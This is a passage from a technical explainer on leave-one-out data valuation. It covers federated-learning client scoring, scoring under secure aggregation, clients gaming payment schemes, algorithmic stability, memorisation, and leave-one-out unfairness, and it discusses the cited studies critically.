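| Clinic left out of round 1 | Parameter, rescaled | Score | Parameter, not rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (or Y) | 2.00 | −0.11 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
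| Z | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

X's score is negative with rescaling and positive without it. With rescaling, removing X gives Z's large update more weight, which happens to bring the parameter exactly to 2. Without rescaling, removing X shortens the model's step in the right direction. The unscaled version therefore tends to reward clients for any progress, including progress the others would have made without them.

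Suppose ten clients take part in a round. For leave-one-out, the server tests the average of all ten local models and the ten averages that each omit one client, which takes 11 evaluations and no retraining. Computing the exact Shapley value for the round requires testing all 1,024 combinations of the ten updates, including the empty one, which is the model from before the round. At ten seconds per evaluation, leave-one-out takes under two minutes per round and the Shapley value takes almost three hours.

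### What a single round misses

With rescaling, Z's score in the first round is 0.89, although Z harms the final model. Its large update helps at first because the parameter is far too low. The score falls to −0.22 in the second round, when Z starts to pull the parameter past 2. The final score is usually an average over the rounds, so a short training run would make Z look helpful.

Even after training has settled, the per-round score understates the harm Z does. With the parameter at 3.33, X and Y send back 2.67 and Z sends back 4.67. Leaving Z out of the average gives 2.67, so Z's score is −1.33 instead of −1.78. X and Y started the round from a model that Z had already pulled upwards, and their updates keep half of that shift.

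Xue and colleagues call the missing part the sequential influence. They estimate a client's full effect on the parameters, $\epsilon_t$, without rerunning anything:

$$\epsilon_t \approx M_t\, \epsilon_{t-1} + (w_t^{-i} - w_t).$$

The last term is the effect of leaving the client out of this round only. $M_t$ describes how much of the earlier effect remains after the other clients' local training, and depends on the curvature of their losses. In the clinic example, $M_t$ is 0.5. Leaving Z out of one round shifts the settled parameter by −0.67, and the full effect is −1.33, because 0.5 × (−1.33) − 0.67 = −1.33.

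The estimate works well when the loss curves upwards everywhere and the learning rate is small. For neural networks, the bound on its error can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Dropping the sequential part prevents this, but then a client scores zero in every round it isn't picked for. If the server picks 5 of 100 clients per round, the other 95 score zero. Xue and colleagues compromise by treating each layer separately and dropping the sequential part only where needed. In their hardest setting, the estimated effects on the loss had a correlation of 0.62 with the effects from actual retraining.

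### Few clients, each with a lot of data

Training noise is a smaller problem for clients than for single records, because a client's data have a larger effect on the model and there are fewer scores to compute. With five hospitals, repeating the full-run version with ten seeds takes 60 trainings. The per-round version has no seed noise between the models it compares, because it builds them all from the same local models. But its scores describe only one training run, and they are imprecise if the validation set is small.

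This advantage shrinks as the number of clients grows. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) simulated only five clients in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* because most contribution scores move towards zero when there are many. They add that real collaborations between organisations usually have few members. Even in small groups, clients with similar data score near zero, just as nearly identical records do.

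Two studies from 2021 tested leave-one-out with more clients. In *Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation for Horizontal Federated Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2021) divided 5,000 text messages among 50 clients and trained a logistic regression to detect spam. They scored each client by retraining without it, then retrained without the highest-scoring clients and, separately, without the lowest-scoring ones. The results did not differ significantly, so leave-one-out failed to distinguish the two groups. It failed again when they corrupted a fifth of the messages by deleting some of their words.

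Part of the reason is probably that the effects were small. An average client held only 2% of the data and the validation set had 572 messages, so many scores must have been tied or nearly tied. The running time also grew almost in proportion to the number of clients, from 250 seconds for 100 clients to 1,136 seconds for 500.

*FedCCEA* (Shyn, Kim and Kim, 2021) tested leave-one-out on 20 clients with very different data. Each client had only two of the ten digits in a handwritten-digit task, and five of the 62 characters in a task with both letters and digits. In the digit task, removing the clients that leave-one-out ranked lowest sometimes hurt the model more than removing those it ranked highest. An approximate Shapley value had the same problem.

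Shyn and colleagues also removed every client whose score was zero or negative and trained again.

| Data | All 20 clients | Without leave-one-out's zero scorers | Without the Shapley value's zero scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 85.60% | 85.29% (1 removed) | 74.29% (11 removed) |
| Letters and digits | 59.64% | 54.65% (4 removed) | 50.52% (9 removed) |

Removing clients based on leave-one-out scores did less harm than removing them based on Shapley values, mainly because leave-one-out marked fewer clients for removal. On the letter data, the model lost about 1.2 points per removed client with leave-one-out and 1.0 with the Shapley value. Removing even a few clients together can take away most of the examples of some letter.

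### Choosing and weighting clients

Per-round scores are more useful when only some clients have relevant data. In *Beyond Non-IID*, Xie, Su and Mi (2026) study a learner who wants a model for their own purpose and has only a small data set to test it on. In each round, the learner leaves out one client at a time and uses the rescaled average to compute how much the loss on this data set rises. The learner then keeps the five clients with the highest scores out of 20 and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

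They tested this on photographs from CIFAR-10 and varied how much the class proportions differed between the learner and the clients.

| Difference between the data sets | Five random clients | H-Ensemble (combines models from several sources) | Leave-one-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 68.3% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Moderate | 83.3% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Small | 85.1% | 86.8% | 85.5% |

The gain is large when the clients' data differ a lot and disappears when they are similar, presumably because it then matters little which clients are picked. The size of the gain is uncertain. Xie and colleagues report the first setting twice, the second time with 90.3% for their method and 56.5% for random clients. As they describe the algorithm, all available clients train before the learner picks five, so their method may use up to four times as much local training as a random choice of five. A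 test set of 50 images worked almost as well as one of 2,000, but 10 images were too few.

One detail of Xie and colleagues' weighting formula seems to be wrong. A client with a negative score Δ gets a weight based on $\epsilon^{1/|\Delta|}$, where ε is a small constant. They write that more harmful clients get smaller weights, but if ε is below 1, these clients get larger ones. With ε = 0.01, a score of −0.1 gives $10^{-20}$ and a score of −1 gives 0.01. This matters only in rounds when fewer than five clients have positive scores.

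*Influence-Oriented Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to each client separately. It measures how leaving out each other client affects a given client's loss, and uses the results to weight clients' contributions to a model made for that client.

Full-run leave-one-out can also be used to judge scores that take less computation. In *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*, Jiang, Roth and colleagues (2023) trained models to outline structures in eye photographs and prostate scans, each from six medical sources. They retrained without each source and treated the results as the true contributions. The sources' shares of the training data, which federated averaging uses as weights, had a correlation of −0.40 with these contributions for the eye photographs and 0.03 for the scans. With only six sources, neither correlation differs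 significantly from zero, but a source's size was a poor guide to its contribution.

Their own score multiplies how far the direction of a client's update differs from that of the others by the error of the model without the client on that client's data. This error is closer to leave-one-out cross-validation than to valuation. Yet the combined score correlated with the retraining results at 0.95 for the eye photographs and 0.93 for the scans.

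For the eye photographs, weighting the average by the score raised the mean overlap with the correct outlines from 78.3% to 83.1%. Most of the gain came from one unusual source, whose overlap rose from 40.8% to 57.3%. That source would still have done better training alone, where it reached 79.8%.

### When the server can't see the updates

All of this requires the server to have each client's local model, which is a privacy risk because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from a single client's update. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random, but the random numbers cancel in the sum.

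The server can no longer compute a leave-one-out score, because it can't subtract an update it never sees. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, point out that each client still can. It knows its own update $U_i$, already scaled by its weight, and the combined model M, so it can test M − $U_i$ on a shared test set and report

$$v(M) - v(M - U_i),$$

where v is the utility. This is the version without rescaling. The server has no way to check the reported number. If four clients each have an honest score of 1 and the server divides a payment in proportion, each gets 25%. A client that reports 5 gets 62.5%.

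Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two alternatives that work with secure aggregation. The first, Fair-Private, averages the leave-one-out score with the gain from adding only the client's update to the starting model $M_0$:

$$\alpha(i) = \tfrac12\big[v(M) - v(M-U_i) + v(M_0+U_i) - v(M_0)\big].$$

The server then rescales the results to a fixed total. The method uses the two extreme cases in the Shapley average, where a client joins all the other clients or none of them, but clients still report their own scores.

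The second, Everybody-Else, scores each client using the other clients' reports. Client j reports how much better the full model performs than the model with only j's update, and how much better the model without j's update performs than the starting model. Both differences measure what the other clients' updates achieve. To score client i, the server adds up the reports from everyone except i, then again rescales the scores to a fixed total.

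The earlier example of hospitals A, B and C can illustrate this if we treat its accuracies as those of combined updates in one round. Accuracy starts at 50, and the three together raise it by 30 points. C reports (80 − 60) + (84 − 50) = 54, A reports 34 and B reports 38. A's score before rescaling is the sum of B's and C's reports, 38 + 54 = 92.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 4 | −4 |
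| Shapley | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| Fair-Private | 14.4 | 12.2 | 3.3 |
| Everybody-Else | 11.0 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Fair-Private comes close to the Shapley value here. Everybody-Else gives the same order but much more equal scores, here and in general. A client's report equals twice the total gain minus 2α(i), so if everyone is honest, Everybody-Else is equivalent to adding the same constant to every client's Fair-Private score before rescaling. Because of this constant, the method also rewards clients that contribute nothing, which Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept in order to prevent manipulation.

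But Everybody-Else doesn't fully prevent clients from manipulating the scores. The paper acknowledges that a client can lower the others' scores by reporting too little, and suggests using a median or looking for suspicious reports. Because the total is fixed, lowering the others' scores also raises the client's own share. If C reports 0 instead of 54, the scores before rescaling are 38 for A, 34 for B and 72 for C. C then gets 15 of the 30 points, more than A or B. Still, if the server rejects negative reports, a client can't get more than 1/(N − 1) of the total, where N is the number of clients. By contrast, a client that reports its own Fair-Private score can claim almost everything.

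Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on three medical image collections and CIFAR-10, each divided among nine clients with different data. They calculated the scores in the tenth round and compared the resulting client rankings with those from exact Shapley values, which they computed by retraining on every combination of clients.

| Data | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
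|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain scans | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tissue samples | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The two new scores gave similar results, as the algebra predicts. Leave-one-out also did worse with more clients. On CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with a per-round Shapley value fell from 0.79 with 6 clients to 0.43 with 15, while both new scores stayed above 0.85. These figures measure only agreement with the Shapley value, not how accurately a score predicts the harm to the model if a client leaves.

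The new scores also did better in practical tests. When one of nine clients deliberately mislabelled its data, the new scores ranked that client lowest more often than leave-one-out did. When the clients had different amounts of label noise, weighting them by the new scores gave a lower loss than weighting them equally or by leave-one-out scores.

### Paying clients

Rewards give clients a reason to manipulate their scores. Pejo and colleagues mention MELLODDY, a project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together for drug discovery. A company in such a group might want a larger share of the proceeds without harming the model.

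In one tested attack, a client sends an update designed to maximise its own score, training directly on the server's validation data and taking the other clients' updates into account. With five clients holding similar tabular data, the attack raised the attacker's leave-one-out score by about 21 times its honest value on average, and its approximate Shapley value by 2.4 times. When the clients' data differed, the increases were 39 times for leave-one-out and 0.4 times for the Shapley value. The absolute increases were smaller for leave-one-out, but its honest scores are so close to zero that a small change can largely determine the payments.

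The attacker needs both the validation data and the other clients' updates. Secure aggregation hides the updates, but self-reported scores require the server to give every client the test set. Pejo and colleagues note that the attack also lowers the model's validation loss, which makes it look like a useful contribution. But the attacker has fitted the model to those data, so the improvement may not carry over to new patients.

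Shapley-type scores don't reliably identify bad data either. In another of their tests, the labels of five clients were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% random. With federated averaging, the approximate Shapley value gave the clean client 20.3% of the credit and the client with fully random labels 18.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Simply comparing the direction of each client's update with that of the combined update separated the two better, giving them 21.5% and 17.3%.

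A consortium that pays its clients also has to decide which improvements to reward. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored clients by how much they improved a model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and its fairness between groups. No client was best on all three, so payments based on accuracy alone can overlook clients who make the model safer to use.

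For groups with no validation data that everyone trusts, *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying clients when their updates agree with those of other clients more often than chance would produce. When five clients trained a model to spot missing components on circuit boards, the method gave a lower reward to the client with poor data. It needs no test set, but it assumes that most clients are honest, and it rewards agreement rather than improvement in the model.

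## What does it show about stability, and about arbitrary decisions?

Researchers also use leave-one-out to judge learning algorithms. An algorithm is stable if removing any one record barely changes the model it produces, so every record has a small leave-one-out value. A stable algorithm does nearly as well on new cases as on its training data. If an algorithm is unstable, a patient's diagnosis can depend on whether the hospital trained on some unrelated patient's record.

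### Stability and the gap between training and test error

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define uniform stability as a limit β on what one removal can do. For every training set S, every record i in S and every case z,

$$\big|\,\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S \setminus \{i\}), z)\,\big| \le \beta,$$

where A(S) is the model that the algorithm produces from S and ℓ is its loss on z. The limit has to hold for the worst combination of data set, record and case. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define weaker versions that take an average over some of these. Error stability, for example, limits only the change in the average loss over all possible cases, which is the size of the leave-one-out value on an infinitely large validation set.

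A model usually has a lower loss on its training data than on new cases. Stability limits this advantage, for the following reason.

1. Suppose the hospital swaps patient i's record for that of a new patient from the same population and retrains. Both patients are random draws, so the new model's expected loss on the new patient equals the original model's expected loss on patient i, which is the expected training loss.
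2. The original model's expected loss on the new patient is the expected test loss, because that patient had no part in its training.
3. The expected gap between training and test loss is therefore the difference between two models' losses on the same patient, and their training sets differ by one swapped record. A swap is one removal and one addition, each of which changes the loss by at most β, so the expected gap is at most 2β.

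An unlucky training set can have a larger gap. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where n is the number of training records and M is the largest possible loss. The right-hand side approaches the training loss as n grows only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n.

Algorithms that penalise large parameters do better than that, with β shrinking as 1/n. Suppose the algorithm minimises the average loss plus λ times the squared length of the parameter vector. Let κ be the largest length of any record's features and σ the most that the loss can change per unit change in the prediction. One record then contributes at most σκ/n to the slope of the total, while the penalty adds a curvature of 2λ in every direction, so removing the record moves the parameters by at most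 σκ/(2λn). This changes any prediction by at most κ times as much, and the loss by at most σ times that:

$$\beta \le \frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

For a support vector machine with σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 records, β is at most 0.005, so the training and test losses differ by at most 0.01 on average over training sets. The guarantee for a single training set is much weaker. If the loss is capped at 1, the gap is at most 0.82 with 95% probability, which is barely better than the limit of 1 that the cap already sets. With 100,000 records, the bound falls to 0.08.

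These bounds don't apply directly to accuracy. An answer is either right or wrong, so its loss can only change by 0 or 1, and β has to be 1 unless the algorithm always returns the same model. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this with a loss that changes gradually with the model's score and is never below the 0-1 loss. This limits the error rate on new patients, but individual diagnoses can still flip. If a patient's score is 0.001 above the cut-off, a drop of 0.005 reverses the diagnosis. The theory also assumes a deterministic algorithm that ignores the order of the data, which excludes most neural network training.

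### Stable algorithms produce small values

If the utility is the negative of the average validation loss, every leave-one-out value lies between −β and β, because it is an average of changes that are each at most β in size. In the support vector machine example, no patient's record can have a value above 0.005, and doubling λ halves that limit. An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable, and every record has a value of zero. Small values may therefore result from a heavy penalty and be weak evidence about the quality of the data.

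Differential privacy has a similar effect on algorithms that add randomness to training to protect the people in the data. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set R of possible models,

$$P[A(S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(S') \in R] + \delta.$$

With small ε and δ, it is hard to tell from the model whether one person's record was in the data.

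Wu and colleagues use this to limit how far apart the values of two examples can be. Write ε′(k) for $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ plus a small term that depends on δ, using the privacy guarantee for k training records. The limits are

$$\text{leave-one-out: } \varepsilon'(n-1), \qquad \text{Shapley: } \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\varepsilon'(k).$$

The theorem states these limits for the values themselves, but the proof covers only differences between values, which is enough for rankings. The leave-one-out values of i and j differ by U(D∖{j}) − U(D∖{i}). The sets D∖{j} and D∖{i} have n − 1 records each and differ in one record, so the guarantee for n − 1 records applies. The difference between two Shapley values averages similar comparisons over sets of every size.

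With a fixed amount of added noise, privacy is weaker in smaller data sets, so ε′(k) is largest for small k and the Shapley limit falls more slowly than the leave-one-out limit as n grows. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for uniformly stable algorithms. If β is C/n, the limit is C/(n − 1) for leave-one-out and C(1 + ln(n − 1))/(n − 1) for the Shapley value. For 100,000 records, the Shapley limit is more than 12 times the leave-one-out limit.

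Wu and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value has a better chance than leave-one-out of separating good data from bad when training is private or stable. This is plausible, but upper limits on the values don't show how far apart the values are. The limits can also be too loose to matter. With ε = 1, $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ is 1.72, which is more than the range of a loss between 0 and 1. And if developers add more noise for smaller data sets to keep ε the same, the limits for the two methods are equal.

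### Memorising rare cases

Stability theory makes it sound as if a good algorithm should never depend much on a single example. Neural networks often do, and Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that they may have to. He measures how much an example affects the model's prediction for that same example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P[A(S) \text{ is right about } i] - P[A(S \setminus \{i\}) \text{ is right about } i],$$

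where the probabilities are over seeds. This memorisation score is the expected leave-one-out value when example i is the entire validation set. A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because the example was in the training data.

Leave-one-out cross-validation measures the second probability, so the average memorisation score is the training accuracy minus the cross-validated accuracy. Feldman proves that, on average over training sets, this score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, apart from the negligible effect of training on one fewer example. A network that gets 100% of its training images right and 80% of new ones has an average score of 0.2, the same as if it had fully memorised one label in five and none of the others.

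He explains that this can be useful because data come from many subpopulations, most of them rare. Suppose 1,000 training X-rays include exactly one with an unusual pattern. If about 1 in 1,000 future patients has this pattern, learning from that X-ray could raise accuracy by about 0.1 points. If only 1 in a million has it, memorising the label gains almost nothing. One X-ray isn't enough to tell which is true, so a model can get the benefit only by memorising every such case, including the useless ones. The same holds for a lone example that may be mislabelled, as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other. A model doesn't need to memorise a wrong label among many similar examples, because the others show what the label should be.

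Feldman calculates how much an algorithm's error increases if it doesn't memorise, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. An algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is itself about 15% in a task with ten classes. Feldman assumes that the algorithm can't predict the label of a subpopulation without an example from it, which is less true when subpopulations resemble each other.

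Feldman and Zhang tested the theory with their subset-based estimates. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of random images was removed. So the memorised images were more useful than average, even though many were outliers or mislabelled. Earlier researchers had concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation, because they found that regularisation can make a network much worse at fitting random labels without hurting its accuracy on real ones. Feldman and Zhang reply that those regularised networks still memorised many labels.

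*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear whether the theory's results carry over to more typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Differential privacy limits memorisation. Feldman shows that an (ε, δ)-private algorithm can't have a memorisation score above $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$, so it must do worse on data with many rare cases, and most of the loss falls on small groups. He cites experiments in which private training reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same models without privacy. On handwritten digits, where the examples vary less, the figures were 98% and 99.2%. Better methods may narrow the gap, but by Feldman's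 argument they can't close it.

### When someone else's record changes the result

Memorisation concerns the effect of a record on its own prediction. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, look at its effect on other people. Their example is a loan applicant in reasonable financial health whose approval depends on whether an unrelated person had applied to the same bank and ended up in its training data. They argue that such a decision is unfair because it is arbitrary. For a person x, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

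$$\text{LUF}(x) = \max_{i,\,k}\, \big|\, P[A(S) \text{ predicts } k \text{ for } x] - P[A(S \setminus \{i\}) \text{ predicts } k \text{ for } x]\, \big|,$$

where i is any training record and k is any possible prediction. If training is deterministic, each probability is 0 or 1, so the result is 1 if any single removal changes the person's prediction and 0 otherwise. Averaged over people, it is the share whose prediction would change if the right record were missing.

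Leave-one-out unfairness differs from average stability, which measures the change in the loss on the removed example itself, averaged over all examples. Black and Fredrikson construct a rule for three data points in which removing any point leaves the error on that point unchanged, so average stability is perfect. Yet every point's prediction changes when some other point is removed, so everyone has the maximum unfairness. An algorithm with low leave-one-out unfairness for everyone, however, is also stable on average.

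A nearest-neighbour classifier can be stable on average but unstable in the worst case. With 1,000 records and three neighbours, removing a random record has at most a 0.3% chance of changing a given patient's prediction, because only the three nearest records vote. But if those three vote two to one for pneumonia and the fourth-nearest record is labelled healthy, removing either pneumonia record brings in the fourth and reverses the vote. This patient's leave-one-out unfairness is therefore 1.

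Differential privacy limits leave-one-out unfairness to the same $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$ that limits memorisation. If p and q are the probabilities of approving a loan with and without someone's record, privacy requires p ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$q + δ. Since q is at most 1, p − q is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ − 1 + δ. With δ = 0, this limit is 0.105 for ε = 0.1, but for ε = 1 it is 1.72, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Applying the privacy condition to refusals as well as approvals gives a tighter limit of $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.46 for ε = 1.

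A low leave-one-out unfairness score doesn't mean a decision has a good reason. If a bank tossed a coin for every applicant, nobody's data would matter and the score would be zero. Private training adds noise, so a decision may depend on the random seed instead of a stranger's record.

### The experiments

For each of five data sets, Black and Fredrikson trained one neural network on the full training set and 100 more (50 for the face data) that each left out one randomly chosen record. They used the same random seed and initial weights throughout and turned off random variation in GPU computations. Then they counted the cases for which at least one of the leave-one-out models gave a different prediction from the full model.

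| Data | Prediction | Training examples | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | seizure or not, from brain recordings | 8,000 | 4% |
| German Credit | creditworthy or not | 800 | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | type of clothing | 60,000 | 6–8% |
| Adult | income above $50,000 or not | 15,000 | 10% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | same person in two photographs or not | 6,900 | 77% |

All the shares are approximate, and the paper's introduction says that up to 7% of the data is affected, which fits neither of the last two rows. The shares are also probably too low as estimates of leave-one-out unfairness, which considers every possible removal. On Adult, Black and Fredrikson tried only 100 of about 15,000 possible removals.

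The face result needs more caution than the others because the program generated new random pairs of photographs during training. The models therefore differed in more than the missing picture. An appendix to *Leave-one-out Unfairness* repeats the test with a fixed set of pairs and 25 removals. The share was still about 69%, but the model's accuracy was 76% instead of 87%.

Some of the predictions that changed had been confident. The full Adult model gave a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a college degree an 87% chance of earning more than $50,000. A model trained without the record of a 39-year-old man who had left school in 11th grade and worked in the service industry made the opposite prediction. Removing his record changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the data set. If each of the 100 removals had changed a random 2%, together they would have changed the predictions for 87% of people.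 The actual figure was 10%, so the removals must mostly have changed the predictions for the same people, even if his record had an unusually large effect.

The share of people affected by a removal didn't follow accuracy or the gap between training and test performance. The German Credit model had a gap of 25 points and the Adult model only 3, but a larger share was affected on Adult. When the gap is small, errors are about equally frequent before and after a removal, but they can be about different people.

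Black and Fredrikson also tested two ways of making models resistant to small changes in the input. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to cause mistakes, roughly doubled the share affected on most data sets and nearly tripled it on German Credit, though one of the two versions they tried didn't raise it on the seizure data. Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of each input, changed the share by less than 1 percentage point on most data sets. So a model that resists small changes to a person's own data can still be sensitive to changes in other people's data.

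Linear models were much steadier, except on the face data, where the linear model was right only 58% of the time. On all the data sets except the clothes, the affected predictions were within 10 points of a 50% probability. This matters for the fairness argument because any rule with a cut-off has people close to it, and a small change in the data will move some of them across. A reversal is harder to justify for someone the model had placed far from the cut-off.

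### The removed person or the training run?

The experiment doesn't establish that the woman's prediction depended on that man's data. Even with a fixed seed, removing one record can change the order of the others, the problem described earlier for paired seeds. Black and Fredrikson fixed the seed and the initial weights, but they don't describe keeping the order the same, so some of the changed predictions may come from a change in order and not from the missing record.

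Suppose a person gets a loan in 60% of training runs with one man's record in the training data and in 59.9% without it, so that the average effect of his record over seeds is 0.001. If removing his record acts like choosing a new seed, the loan decision will still differ between a run with it and a run without it 48% of the time. With 100 such removals, at least one will almost certainly change the decision. The experiment would then count this person as affected, although no single record has much effect on their chance of getting the loan.

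Black and Fredrikson's comparison fits this explanation. When they trained the same model with 100 different seeds, about as many predictions changed as when they removed records. Changing the seed affected more predictions than removing records on German Credit and the clothing data, and fewer on Adult and the seizure data. The stability of linear models also fits, because the order of the data matters less when the loss has a single minimum. But linear models also can't bend their boundary around a single example, so they would be more stable even if this explanation were wrong.

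A better test would skip the removed record without changing the other records' places in the training order. It would also retrain on the full data in a different order to see how many predictions change when no record is removed. Repeating each removal with many seeds would show whether the same person's prediction keeps changing in the same direction. The definition already allows for this because it compares probabilities, which become zeros and ones when the seed is fixed.

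Two recent studies measured how much predictions change when no training data is removed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 models for each combination of medical image type and network design, changing only the initial weights of the last layer. Almost all of the models in each group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, yet the share of images they disagreed about ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound, depending on the data and the network. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, an October 2026 benchmark for deleting data from language models, compares models trained with and without particular data. It reran only one model on unchanged data, with three seeds. For that model, deleting a single example changed the predictions by no more than about twice the noise between reruns. Across models,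 the median change was 0.035 for deleting one example and 0.477 for deleting a whole class.

Some of these dependences are not accidents. When Feldman and Zhang found that one training image strongly influenced a test image, the two usually looked alike. A model may correctly diagnose a patient's rare condition only because one earlier patient in the training data had it. The new patient's leave-one-out unfairness is high, but for a good reason. Averaging over seeds removes effects caused by the order of training, but not this one.

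For an applicant, it makes little difference whether the cause is a stranger's record or a seed, since neither has anything to do with their finances, but the remedies differ. If the cause is the seed, developers can train many models and take a majority vote. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend this, and suggest sending a case to an expert when the models disagree. Voting also limits the effect of removing a record. One record barely changes the share of models that approve an applicant, so the outcome changes only for people close to an even split. This requires more training and gives experts more cases to review.

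Developers' choices about data can also change how many people get arbitrary results. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) compare training sets of equal size that differ in a few records. For each set, they measure the share of people on whom the models with training loss below a fixed threshold disagree. On data used to predict income, changing how missing entries were filled in moved this share from 14% to 24%. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that replacing a record with one that is harder to classify can't increase the disagreement, because the harder record raises the loss of every acceptable model and fewer models stay below the threshold. The result depends on using the same threshold for both data sets, and they note that real choices about data rarely change just one record.

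Not everyone regards disagreement between models as a fault. If every lender used the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejected would be rejected everywhere, while lenders with different models give that person another chance. Ganesh and colleagues describe a view that consistency matters more when the question is factual or only one organisation decides, as with a diagnosis, and that diversity matters more when several organisations decide or the question involves values. A different prediction also doesn't always lead to a different decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which studies selective college admissions, notes that research on this kind of arbitrariness generally doesn't test whether it remains after people use their judgement to make the final decisions.

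### Finding examples that widen gaps between groups

Leave-one-out can also help with a more familiar kind of unfairness, in which a model works better for one group than for another. Developers can change the utility from accuracy to the negative of the performance gap between the groups. A contributor's value is then positive if including it narrows the gap and negative if including it widens the gap.

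Suppose the model trained on data from hospitals A, B and C detects 85% of pneumonia cases in patients under 65 and 75% in older patients, a gap of 10 points. These figures, like the earlier accuracies, are invented.

| Hospital left out | Detected, under 65 | Detected, 65 and over | Gap | Value for the gap | Value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85% | 75% | 10 | | |
| A | 80% | 68% | 12 | 2 | 6 |
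| B | 79% | 74% | 5 | −5 | 4 |
| C | 90% | 74% | 16 | 6 | −4 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the consortium should drop C, but C's data narrow the gap by 6 points, mostly by lowering detection in younger patients. B's data widen the gap by 5 points, but dropping B would be a mistake because its data improve detection in both groups, and more so in the younger one. The gap alone doesn't show whether a hospital's data help one group or harm the other, so the developers should also compute a leave-one-out value for each group. As long as the same group stays ahead, a hospital's value for the gap is its value for older patients minus its value for younger ones. For B, this is 1 − 6 = −5.

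Another option is the worst-group accuracy that Compton and colleagues used for chest X-rays.

Scoring each group separately also makes the effects of rare cases easier to see. If a group makes up 2% of the validation data, a record that raises the group's accuracy by 1 point adds only 0.02 points to overall accuracy. But with 1,000 validation patients, the group has only 20 people, so most records will score zero for that group unless the developers add validation patients from it or use the loss instead of accuracy.

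If fifty similar records together cause a fairness gap, removing any one of them may hardly change it, so leave-one-out can miss their effect. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) instead uses Shapley values to decide how much weight each training example should get.
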